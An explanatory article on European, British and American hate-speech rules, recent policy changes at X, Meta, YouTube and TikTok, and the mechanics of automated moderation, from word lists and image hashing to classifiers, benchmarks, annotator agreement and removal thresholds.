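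David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned that Germany's Network Enforcement Act would encourage companies to delete lawful posts. Companies risked fines for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting lawful ones, and the 24-hour deadline left little time to consider context. The government answered that companies already had a duty to delete illegal posts once they knew of them, and that they would not be fined for isolated mistakes. In 2019 German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete count of complaints, not for failing to delete posts.

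The Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to nearly all online services since February 2024. A platform that knows about illegal content must act quickly or lose its protection from liability, but the Act sets no 24-hour deadline. A sufficiently precise notice counts as proof that the platform knows about a post. The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to national laws, and it forbids governments to impose a general duty to search for illegal posts.

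The Act also protects the person who wrote the post. NetzDG originally gave the writer no right to a review. Under the DSA, a platform must give reasons for removing a post, even one that broke only the platform's own rules, and must consider the writer's complaint. It must also respect users' fundamental rights when it enforces its rules. If the Cologne man's post were removed today, he would have a much stronger right to an explanation than he had under the 2017 law.

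Articles 34 and 35 also require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression, and then to reduce them. In its first annual report, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, stressed that these risks concern a platform's design and large-scale effects, not individual posts (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). A platform may therefore leave up a legal insult, but it may still have to explain to the Commission what happens when its software recommends thousands of them.

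On 20 January 2025, the European Commission brought its code of conduct on illegal hate speech under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and seven other services signed the revised version, called the Code of conduct+. They promised their best efforts to review at least two thirds of notices from "Monitoring Reporters" within 24 hours. These reporters are non-profit or public bodies with expertise in hate speech. The promise doesn't cover how often companies delete posts. According to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025), the largest platforms must now have independent auditors check whether they kept the code, and the Commission may count adherence as a way of reducing risk. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies with the DSA.

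Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. Platforms must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and take illegal posts down swiftly once they learn of them. They must give priority to certain crimes, including stirring up hatred over race, religion or sexual orientation. In 2022 ministers dropped planned duties on "legal but harmful" posts seen by adults, after critics called the duties a threat to free speech. Since July 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have also had to shield them from posts that are abusive about race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment, even if the posts are legal.

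| | Status | Time allowed for a reported post | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG (Germany) | In force October 2017; mostly repealed May 2024 | 24 hours if obviously illegal; otherwise usually 7 days | €50 million |
| EU code of conduct | Voluntary; 2016, revised 2025 | Review within 24 hours: most notices under the 2016 code, two thirds of Monitoring Reporters' notices under the 2025 one | None |
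| Digital Services Act (EU) | Largest platforms since August 2023 | No fixed limit; the platform must act promptly | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Duties on illegal content since March 2025 | No fixed limit; "swiftly" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Laws outside Europe also affect what the companies block. Facebook blocked fewer than 10,000 items under local law in the second half of 2014. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure for Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025 at more than 27 million. That total covers every kind of illegal content, and is high partly because a few countries, such as Indonesia, require Meta to block posts automatically.

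### X chooses softer penalties

Twitter's new owner cut back its rules while European law was becoming stricter. In *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*, dated 17 April 2023, Twitter announced that it would label some tweets that might break its hateful conduct rule and make them harder to find, instead of removing them as it had before. It called this more proportionate, and more open than the hidden demotion that it and other platforms had used until then. Twitter also promised not to place ads beside labelled tweets. Users could send feedback on labels applied to their tweets, but at first Twitter did not guarantee a reply or a correction.

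Twitter also deleted a sentence from the rule that month. Since 2018, that sentence had forbidden users to harass transgender people by deliberately using the wrong gender for them (misgendering) or the name they used before transition (deadnaming). Ortutay (2023) reported the deletion on 18 April in *Twitter quietly removes policy against deadnaming transgender people*, and connected it with the announcement of labels the day before. According to Engadget's *Twitter quietly reversed its policies to allow for intentional deadnaming and misgendering*, archived copies of the page suggest that Twitter had made the change on 8 April. Sarah Kate Ellis, president of the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, said the change made Twitter less safe for users and advertisers and put it out of step with TikTok, Pinterest and Meta.

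In early 2024 X seemed to restore part of its ban on misgendering and deadnaming under its harassment rule. Within days it had limited the clause to places where local law requires it, as Engadget's *X walks back its misgendering policy after right-wing complaints* reported. Musk said that a court judgment in Brazil had forced the change. The clause remains in X's *Abuse and Harassment* policy, which says X will only reduce the visibility of such posts, and only after the target complains. Tech Policy Press' *X's Updated Misgendering and Deadnaming Policy Should Concern All Social Media Users* objected that hardly any country has such a law, so X had promised almost nothing.

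*Two years after the takeover* (2024), by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, compared archived versions of X's rules from October 2022 to October 2024 and found that the penalties had changed most. By the end of that period, X relied mainly on limiting a post's reach and reserved suspension for severe violations such as violent threats and targeted harassment. It kept its ban on attacking people for any of the traits on its list, extended its rule on violent threats and added a provision on coded language that incites violence. It also removed a sentence naming women, people of colour and LGBTQ people as frequent targets of abuse.

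### Meta's announcement of January 2025

Meta changed its rules and its enforcement on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the changes in a post called "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", and Zuckerberg presented them in a video. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme, which dealt with false claims rather than hateful ones.

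Kaplan argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. The best-known resulting change allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Several deletions drew less attention. Meta's rules no longer list comparisons of a group with cancer or another disease as banned, though they still ban comparisons with bacteria and viruses. Meta dropped its ban on saying that one group is better than another, but still bans unsupported claims about inherent intelligence. It also removed a pandemic-era ban on blaming a group for the coronavirus, and its statement that hate speech creates intimidation and "may promote offline violence".

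Some early lists of these changes overstated them. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) listed comparing black people to farm equipment among the attacks that Meta now allowed, but Meta had only moved that ban to its list of harmful stereotypes. The Independent also cautioned that a deletion from the public page doesn't prove that Meta allows what the deleted text banned, because reviewers follow more detailed instructions.

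The second half of the announcement, on enforcement, may affect more posts. Kaplan said Meta's software would still search for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but the company would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Meta would also require much greater certainty from its software before removing anything, end most demotions of posts that the software had flagged only as possible violations, and more often have several reviewers agree before a removal. It had begun using large language models, which are general text-generating AI, to assess some posts a second time.

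Kaplan justified this with an estimate of Meta's errors. The company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and he thought one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. That would be at least 200,000 wrong decisions a day. He gave no separate estimate for hateful content and did not say how many violations the software had been missing. Zuckerberg admitted in his video that Meta would catch fewer bad posts (lower recall) in order to take down fewer innocent ones (higher precision).

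Kaplan's list of severe violations did not include hateful content, but automated systems still carried out about half of Facebook's removals for hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta has not published a list of the kinds of hateful posts, if any, that it still looks for before anyone reports them.

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented the change as a return to the company's roots. He blamed governments and established media for pushing platforms to censor more and more, and said the recent elections were a sign that the culture was turning back towards free speech. Free-speech groups welcomed the changes. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression in the United States, said they closely followed recommendations it had made in 2024 and would reduce false alarms by software. Inserra (2025), a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Embracing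 Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* that they supported a culture of freer expression well beyond Meta, but also that a private company should be free to moderate as it likes.

Critics suspected another motive, and one told Fortune (2025) that the policy was a tactic to earn favour. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison the year before, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump answered, "Probably." GLAAD's *Meta and Mark Zuckerberg Remove Long-Standing Anti-LGBTQ Hate Speech Policies* (2025) called the platforms unsafe for users and advertisers. The Oversight Board complained in April that the company had announced the changes hastily and had not published any assessment of their effect on human rights.

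EFF's reaction changed within days. It first welcomed looser rules, whatever their political motive, because automated moderation had made many mistakes, including what it called heavy censorship of LGBTQ posts. After reading the new text, it accused Meta of applying its principle selectively and concluded that the company seemed less interested in free expression than in appeasing the incoming administration. The new wording partly supports the charge of selectivity. People also say on television that followers of some religion are mad, yet Meta still forbids users to call a religious group mentally ill and lifted that ban only for gender and sexual orientation. But many of the other deleted bans, such as the one on "I hate" followed by the name of a group, were lifted for every group.

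Sharma (2025) argued in *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards place marginalised groups at serious risk* that Meta was likely in breach of its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. The argument is weaker for adults, since calling a gay man mentally ill is not usually a crime and the Act mostly leaves adults' legal posts alone. It is stronger for children, because the Act requires platforms to keep abuse about sexual orientation from them even when it is legal.

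### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube announced no comparable reversal, but its practice moved in the same direction. In June 2025 *The New York Times* reported that in December 2024 YouTube had told reviewers to leave up videos of public interest even if as much as half of their content broke its rules. The previous limit was a quarter. The change covered discussions of subjects such as elections, race and gender, and YouTube described it as an update to its long-standing exceptions. In April 2025 the newsletter *User Mag* had reported that YouTube's hate speech policy no longer included "gender identity and expression" in its list of traits. YouTube said that it had only edited the text and that enforcement had not changed. Outsiders can't check that without the reviewers' instructions, though the policy still lists gender.

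TikTok kept its ban on hateful content when it rewrote its guidelines in 2025. The larger change came in January 2026, when American pressure to separate from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, led TikTok to hand its American operation to a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. The joint venture makes the final decisions on moderation policy in the United States.

### American law and the pressure to remove less

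American law has no equivalent to the DSA's duty to act on illegal hate speech, because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech. Section 230 shields companies when they remove lawful posts in good faith, and the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* makes it hard for a state to dictate what a platform's main feed must carry. From 2024, a California law required platforms to report how they defined hate speech and what they did about it. X filed its report while suing the state. An appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, and California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce it.

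US officials who cannot order platforms to remove posts or keep them up have still pressed them to do both. Republican-led states accused the Biden administration of bullying platforms into deleting posts, mainly about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed that case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to take part in unconstitutional censorship. The following month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, opened an inquiry into "censorship" by technology companies. Supporters saw the inquiry as a remedy for users whom the platforms had silenced. But an agency that threatens a company over what it deletes is also using official pressure to influence moderation,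 which is what the Biden administration's critics had complained of.

Advertiser boycotts like the one in 2020 have also become riskier. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers in August 2024, claiming that members had organised an illegal boycott, and within days the federation closed the project through which its members had set common standards on harmful content. In June 2025 the FTC allowed two of the largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that they would not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. A single company may still stop advertising wherever it likes, but a coordinated campaign among agencies could now lead to a lawsuit or action by a regulator.

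The American government has made the same argument against Europe. Vice-President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that European leaders were suppressing speech they disliked. In August the FTC's chairman warned American companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws, such as the DSA and the Online Safety Act, might break American law. The EU argues that illegal hatred also damages free expression, by driving people out of public life. According to the European Commission, when the revised code came out Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, called hatred and polarisation threats to fundamental rights and democracy. His colleague Henna Virkkunen said there was no place for illegal hate "either offline or online".

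The dispute intensified on 5 December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. American officials denounced it as an attack on free speech. Pingen lists the grounds as misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to public data, none of which concerned hateful posts. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. The Commission's wider investigation of X, which began in December 2023 and includes the spread of illegal content, was still open in early 2026.

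## How software finds hateful posts

Platforms need software to find the few posts that break their rules. The large companies use word lists, matching against copies of posts they have already removed, and classifiers. All of these depend on earlier human judgments, some of which become outdated when a rule changes. In January 2025, for example, Meta dropped its ban on "I hate" followed by a group's name, which made the old labels on such posts wrong. A company can instead give a large language model (LLM) the rule in writing, and platforms have begun to use LLMs alongside the older methods.

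### Word lists

The simplest method compares each word in a post with a word list and flags the post if any match. Facebook's early filters worked this way, for example to pick out posts with profanity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook's CTO Is at War With Bad Content*. The method costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why the program flagged a post.

A word list would miss the Cologne man's post because it contains no slur. If the platform adds "vermin" to the list, the program will catch his post, but also advertisements by pest controllers and posts in which victims quote the insult. Writers can also get round a list with new spellings or slang. *How Facebook uses super-efficient AI models to detect hate speech* (2020), by the company's research division, Facebook AI, names slang and deliberate misspelling as things that its software had to recognise in a fraction of a second.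 Word lists still help human reviewers, for instance in the tool that highlights regional slurs for those at Meta.

### Matching copies of removed posts

Many hateful images and slogans circulate as copies, so once a platform has removed one copy, it can use software to find the rest. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file. The same file always gives the same hash. The platform stores the hashes of posts it has removed and checks each new upload's hash against that list. This takes very little time even if the list has millions of entries.

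With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, so anyone could evade the check by saving the picture again at lower quality. To find near copies, a platform needs a hash that gives similar pictures similar codes. A simple one shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, producing a 64-digit code. Two versions of one meme might differ in three digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. The platform decides how many digits can differ for two pictures to still count as a match.

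Cropping defeats this simple version because it shifts the picture across the grid. In November 2020 Facebook introduced SimSearchNet++, an image-matching model that handled crops and blurs better than the previous model, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Meta now matches links, text, images, audio and video, and typically removes exact or nearly identical copies.

Near matching can confuse two memes that share a picture and differ only in a few words of caption. Meta's *Investing in technology* (2022) described an earlier version of SimSearchNet as a tool for detecting such subtle differences, though in connection with misinformation. If a reviewer wrongly judges a news photograph hateful and it goes on the list, the software will remove every copy, including those in posts that criticise what the picture shows. Meta says it rechecks an entry if the figures for it look abnormal. Matching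 also cannot find a post that nobody has judged before, such as the Cologne man's.

### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier begins with a collection of posts that people have labelled 1 if they break the rule and 0 if they don't. A program turns each post into a list of numbers, h. The classifier has a weight for each of these numbers, w, and one extra number, b. It calculates the score as follows:

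p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The expression w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, large positive totals give scores near 1, and large negative ones give scores near 0.

A hypothetical classifier might count only three things in each post: the word "vermin", the name of a religious group, and the word "traps", with weights of 2, 1 and −3, and b = −2.

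| Post | Counts (h) | Correct label | w·h + b | Score p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group "are vermin", rent them nothing | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Vermin traps, half price | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The group's street festival is on Sunday | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The last column shows how wrong each score is, measured by cross-entropy loss. With y as the correct label:

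loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, the loss is −ln p, which is close to 0 for a score near 1 and grows without limit as the score nears 0. A score that is badly wrong therefore adds far more to the loss than one that is slightly wrong. Training changes w and b a little at a time to make the average loss over all the labelled posts as small as possible.

For a single post, the program changes each weight by −η × (p − y) × h and b by −η × (p − y), where η is a small number that sets the step size. The festival announcement has a score of 0.27 and should have 0. With η = 0.5, the weight for the group's name falls from 1 to 0.87 and b falls from −2 to −2.13, which lowers the announcement's score to 0.22. But the hateful post also contains the group's name, so its score drops too, from 0.73 to 0.68. The next step, on the hateful post, will push it back up. After many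 passes through thousands of posts, the weights settle at a compromise between these opposing changes.

Most posts are harmless and easy to classify, and in training their combined loss can outweigh the loss from the few difficult ones. Facebook's engineers dealt with this in one of their systems by using focal loss (Facebook AI, *AI advances to better detect hate speech*, 2020). Focal loss multiplies each post's loss by a factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label. The factor is usually (1 − q)², where q is the probability the classifier gave to that label. In the invented example, the advertisement for traps has about a sixth as much loss as the festival announcement without focal loss and about one two-hundredth as much with it, so training concentrates on the announcement.

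### Retraining on reviewers' decisions

Language changes, so a classifier that nobody retrains gets worse. Meta therefore keeps retraining its classifiers on the labels that its reviewers record, which provide a steady supply of recent examples. But if reviewers mostly judge posts that the current classifier has flagged, their labels contain little information about the hateful posts that it missed.

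In 2020 Facebook introduced RIO (Reinforced Integrity Optimizer), a system for training its classifiers. Engineers normally train a classifier on a fixed set of posts and only then find out how well it works on the live site. RIO instead learns from millions of current posts and uses results from the live site to choose which ones to train on, concentrating on violations that existing classifiers missed, according to Facebook AI's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020). Facebook gave no figure for how many more hateful posts RIO caught. Some posts will still be missed, because somebody has to discover a missed post, for example by reporting it, before anyone can train a classifier on it.

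### From word counts to multilingual models

The invented classifier is a word-count model, the standard approach until the late 2010s. Such models improve on word lists because they weigh words against each other, so "traps" can offset "vermin". But they ignore word order, so they must give "They are vermin, not people" and "They are people, not vermin" the same score.

The next generation of software kept the formula but replaced the word counts in h with hundreds of numbers that depend on how the words combine. A large neural network calculates these numbers. Engineers first pretrain the network on ordinary unlabelled text by blanking out words at random and having it predict the missing ones, a method Google researchers introduced in 2018 with a model called BERT. They then fine-tune the network, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of labelled posts. Pretraining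 gives the network a good deal of information about how language works, so fine-tuning needs far fewer examples of hateful posts, which are scarce.

Facebook's researchers extended the method to many languages. Their *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) presented XLM-R, a single network pretrained on web text in 100 languages. Earlier multilingual models had used Wikipedia, which has too little text in languages such as Burmese and Swahili. The researchers found that a model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text in a language, and the web supplied much more than Wikipedia.

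In such a network, sentences with the same meaning tend to get similar numbers whatever their language, so a classifier can apply what it learned in one language to another. If engineers fine-tune it on labelled English posts and it learns to give "they are vermin" a high score, it will also give the Bulgarian translation a fairly high score, even if no one has labelled a post in Bulgarian. A company can therefore maintain one classifier instead of dozens.

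In May 2020 Facebook was working on using XLM-R to help reviewers, and by November it had deployed the model in its classifiers on Facebook and Instagram. At about that time its software searched for hateful content in 40 languages, according to Facebook AI's *Community Standards report*. People post in more than 160 languages on Meta's services, so most of them had no automated detection. Transfer from other languages also works badly for insults that have no counterpart in them, since a local nickname for a minority may be a harmless word everywhere else.

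Networks of this kind need a lot of computing power because they compare each word of a post with every other word. Doubling a post's length roughly quadruples the work. Facebook developed Linformer, a network that compares each word with a fixed number of summaries of the whole post, so the work grows only in proportion to length. The company was using it on live posts by November 2020.

### Reading images and text together

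Software that scores a meme's picture and caption separately will miss many hateful memes, because each part can be harmless on its own. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a skunk and the sentence "love the way you smell today", which make an insult only when combined. Facebook had already begun to combine the text, image and comments of a post in one model, which it called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings. The Hateful Memes dataset gave outside researchers a way to compare such models.

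The researchers narrowed more than a million images from public American groups to about 46,000 candidates. They dropped memes with slurs, because those can be detected from the text alone. Annotators rebuilt each remaining meme on a similar stock photograph to avoid copyright problems, and others judged whether it was hateful. Where they could, annotators then made "benign confounders" for the hateful memes by changing either the picture or the words just enough to make the meme harmless. With the skunk, the confounders might be the same sentence over a picture of roses, or the same skunk with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell". A model that relies on the words alone will give the same score to a hateful meme and to the harmless version with a different picture, so it must get one of them wrong.

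Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 finished memes. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kiela and colleagues also reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| System | Year | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
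| Image only (best by accuracy) | 2020 | 52.7% | 53.7 |
| Text only | 2020 | 62.8% | 69.0 |
| Best image-and-text model in the original paper | 2020 | 69.5% | 75.4 |
| Competition winner, on a new test set | 2020 | not given | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuned multimodal LLM | 2026 | 83.5% | not given |
| Trained human annotators | 2020 | 84.7% | not given |

The competition attracted more than 3,000 participants. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) described the leading entries as combinations of several image-and-text models, some with extra rules or labels for objects in the picture. The winner's score of 84.5 is an AUROC, so it can't be compared directly with the human accuracy of 84.7%. According to *Hateful Memes*, a page by DrivenData, the company that ran the competition, the top five entries reached only 70 to 75% accuracy, while the best model from the original paper scored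 under 65% on the same new memes.

Multimodal LLMs, which accept both pictures and text, have since replaced those combinations at the top of the rankings. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without special training, the model scored 63.4%, barely better than the text-only model of 2020. Fine-tuning on labels alone raised this to 75.6%. Training in stages raised it to 83.5%, about one point short of the human annotators. The model first learned background facts about each meme, drawn from Wikipedia, then learned to give a verdict, and finally practised on the memes it was least sure about. The background facts probably helped so much because many memes depend on knowing an event or a symbol.

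It is less clear whether a model should explain a meme before judging it. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write an explanation and then a label, accuracy fell to 72%. But *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reported 82% on the Hateful Memes benchmark, up from an earlier 79.9%, with a model that also writes explanations. That model's training rewarded correct verdicts and good explanations instead of only teaching it to imitate examples.

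General-purpose LLMs do less well without special training. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four of the strongest models available in April 2026 on 354 memes from a different collection of harmful memes in general. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% of them correctly, while Kimi K2.6 did little better than chance at ranking harmful memes above harmless ones. The models also used a lot of computing power for each meme, which matters to a company that checks billions of posts.

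### Why labels are noisy

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about hateful content. Raw agreement hides this because hateful posts are so rare. Suppose two reviewers each label 1,000 posts and each marks ten as hateful, but they agree on only five of those. They have still given the same label to 990 posts, an agreement of 99%. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

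κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 1% of posts at random would agree 98.02% of the time. The reviewers' kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In their study of 540,000 tweets, Tonneau and colleagues measured a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.50 among people labelling tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In *HateDay*, an earlier study of 240,000 tweets from the same day, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that the three people who labelled each tweet agreed 93.4% of the time, mostly because so many tweets are plainly harmless. The annotators for Hateful Memes reached a kappa of 0.68 after four hours of training and three pilot rounds.

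Training improves agreement between annotators only up to a point. The HateDay annotators first practised on posts from existing collections until their agreement reached 0.7 on a related measure. They agreed less on the real sample, which suggests that ordinary tweets are harder to judge than the examples researchers collect. The practice scores may also have been higher because the researchers repeated the practice until everyone passed.

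People disagree partly because a short post leaves out who is speaking and why. They may also use different definitions. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, so its annotators labelled a tweet saying "Greens are vermin" as hateful. The 2026 study's definition followed Twitter's own rule and covered race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. HateDay put the average share of hateful tweets at 0.7%, and the 2026 study put it at 0.29%. The different definitions probably explain much of that gap, although HateDay's average also includes separate samples from four countries.

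Disagreement among reviewers affects a classifier's scores. If three out of five reviewers would call a certain kind of post hateful, a score of 0.6 gives the lowest cross-entropy loss for it. A middling score can therefore mean either that the classifier has little information about a post or that reviewers disagree about it. More training data would help only in the first case.

### Why test scores are too optimistic

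Researchers usually test classifiers on collections in which hateful posts are common, often because they built the collections by searching for particular words. On a live platform, the same classifier has to find a few hateful posts among a huge number of others, so a much smaller share of the posts it flags are hateful.

A classifier's precision, the share of the posts it flags that are hateful, depends on how common hateful posts are. For example, a classifier might flag 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of permitted ones. On a test set of 500 hateful and 500 permitted posts, it would flag 400 hateful posts and 25 permitted ones, so its precision would be 94%. On 100,000 ordinary posts, of which 290 are hateful, the same classifier would flag 232 hateful posts and about 4,986 permitted ones, and its precision would fall to 4.4%.

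HateDay measured this effect with average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Averaged over the models and languages tested, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test specific abilities, and 40% on researchers' collections, but only 9.4% on a random sample of tweets. Part of the fall occurs because average precision drops automatically as hateful posts become rarer. A program that assigned scores at random would get less than 1% on the tweets, so the classifiers were much better than guessing. But the 9.4% figure is the one that describes a platform's situation, because a platform has to work with posts as they come.

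The random tweets were also harder to classify for reasons that would remain even if hateful posts were common. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but attacked no protected group, and in several samples these outnumbered the hateful ones. The software gave high scores to tweets that quoted or condemned hateful remarks, and to replies that made no sense without the earlier message. Researchers' collections also focus on different groups from the ones people attack most on Twitter.

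### Perspective API and its closure

Most platforms keep their classifiers private, so outside researchers have relied heavily on one public tool, Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A program sends it text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", along with scores for insult, threat, profanity, severe toxicity and identity attack. It is free and covers 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the *New York Times* used it for their comment sections.

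Toxicity is broader than hateful content. Jigsaw's definition covers rude or unreasonable comments that would probably make others leave a conversation, so a comment that calls a councillor an idiot can get a high score. The identity attack score is closer to what platforms forbid, and researchers who study hateful content often use it instead. In the 2026 study of Twitter, it did better than the free hate speech classifiers that researchers had published, but its precision and recall were too low for removing posts automatically.

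On an ordinary website, far fewer than 80% of the comments that Perspective scores at 0.8 would be toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an artificial collection in which half the comments were toxic. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. It also worked unevenly across languages, giving an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

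Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so the same text could get a different score a year later. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. A study that reported falling toxicity over several years might have been measuring changes in the model.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw plans to shut it down on 31 December, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It has stopped accepting new users and will not help existing users move to other tools. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so researchers can still compare new tools with it.

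Researchers found no full replacement for Jigsaw's Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it without notice, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models from Meta and Google, take a written policy as input, which lets researchers define hateful content as a particular platform does. The results depend on the policy's exact wording, so others can repeat the work only if researchers publish it.

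### Testing a classifier before it can remove posts

Facebook at first used classifiers only to find possibly hateful posts and pass them to reviewers, who decided what to do. By the spring of 2019, the company considered the classifiers accurate enough to remove posts on their own in limited cases.

According to Meta, a new classifier now first runs on current posts without acting on them, recording what it would have done to each one. Reviewers then check its accuracy. Meta uses current posts because a classifier can do well on the older ones it was trained on and still fail on recent slang or news. It tests new matching tools and rate limits in the same way.

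For example, a classifier on trial might flag 10,000 posts that it would have removed. Reviewers check a random 500 and find that 430 broke the rule, so its precision is about 86%, give or take three percentage points. Meta can measure this without wrongly removing any posts. Measuring recall is much harder. If 99,700 posts would have stayed up and 110 of them were hateful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one hateful post, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Meta doesn't publish the accuracy a classifier needs before launch or say whether the trial measures recall.

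After launching a classifier, Meta tracks how many posts it removes, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. If these figures look abnormal, engineers may send a sample of recent decisions to reviewers, or withdraw the classifier if it has clearly broken. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. Appeals reveal wrongful removals better than missed posts, because people whose hateful posts stay up have no reason to appeal.

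## How a classifier's score becomes a removal

Companies usually set two thresholds for a classifier's scores, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.3. The invented three-word classifier gave the Cologne man's post 0.73, so it would go to a reviewer. The street festival announcement scored 0.27, so it would stay up.

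### Removal, demotion, review or nothing

Meta reserves automatic removal for posts that its software finds unambiguous. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, described the system in *Bandits for Online Calibration* (2022). Everything else the software flags competes for reviewers' attention. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 reviewers judged more than 2 million items a day.

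Demotion lets a company act on a score that is too low for removal. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* lists hate speech among the kinds of post the company demotes when its software predicts a violation but nobody has confirmed it. If Meta later confirms the violation, it removes the post. The size of the demotion can depend on how confident the software is and how often the user has broken the rules, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Two people who post the same sentence may therefore reach different shares of their followers.

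When a platform acts on lower scores, it acts on more harmless posts. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU complained about 9,516 demotions for hateful conduct, and Meta reversed 4,358 of them, or 46%. For removals, the share was 12%. People who complain are not a random sample, but this gap would be expected if demotions rest on less certain predictions.

Most posts score low, and the software does nothing about them, though that can change. Meta's system keeps posts in a pool and looks through it again whenever a reviewer becomes free, so a post that nobody checked on Monday can be next for review on Tuesday if it has started to spread.

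### The arithmetic of rare posts

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 are hateful, close to the share that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter. The company tries two thresholds. The looser one flags 80% of the hateful posts and 1% of the harmless ones, while the stricter one flags 50% and 0.1%.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 2,400 | 1,500 |
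| Harmless posts flagged | 9,970 | 997 |
| All posts flagged | 12,370 | 2,497 |
| Precision | 19% | 60% |
| Hateful posts missed | 600 | 1,500 |

If software deleted every post that scored above the looser threshold, four out of five removals would be mistakes, because hateful posts are rare. With the stricter threshold, it would remove 8,973 fewer harmless posts but miss 900 more hateful ones.

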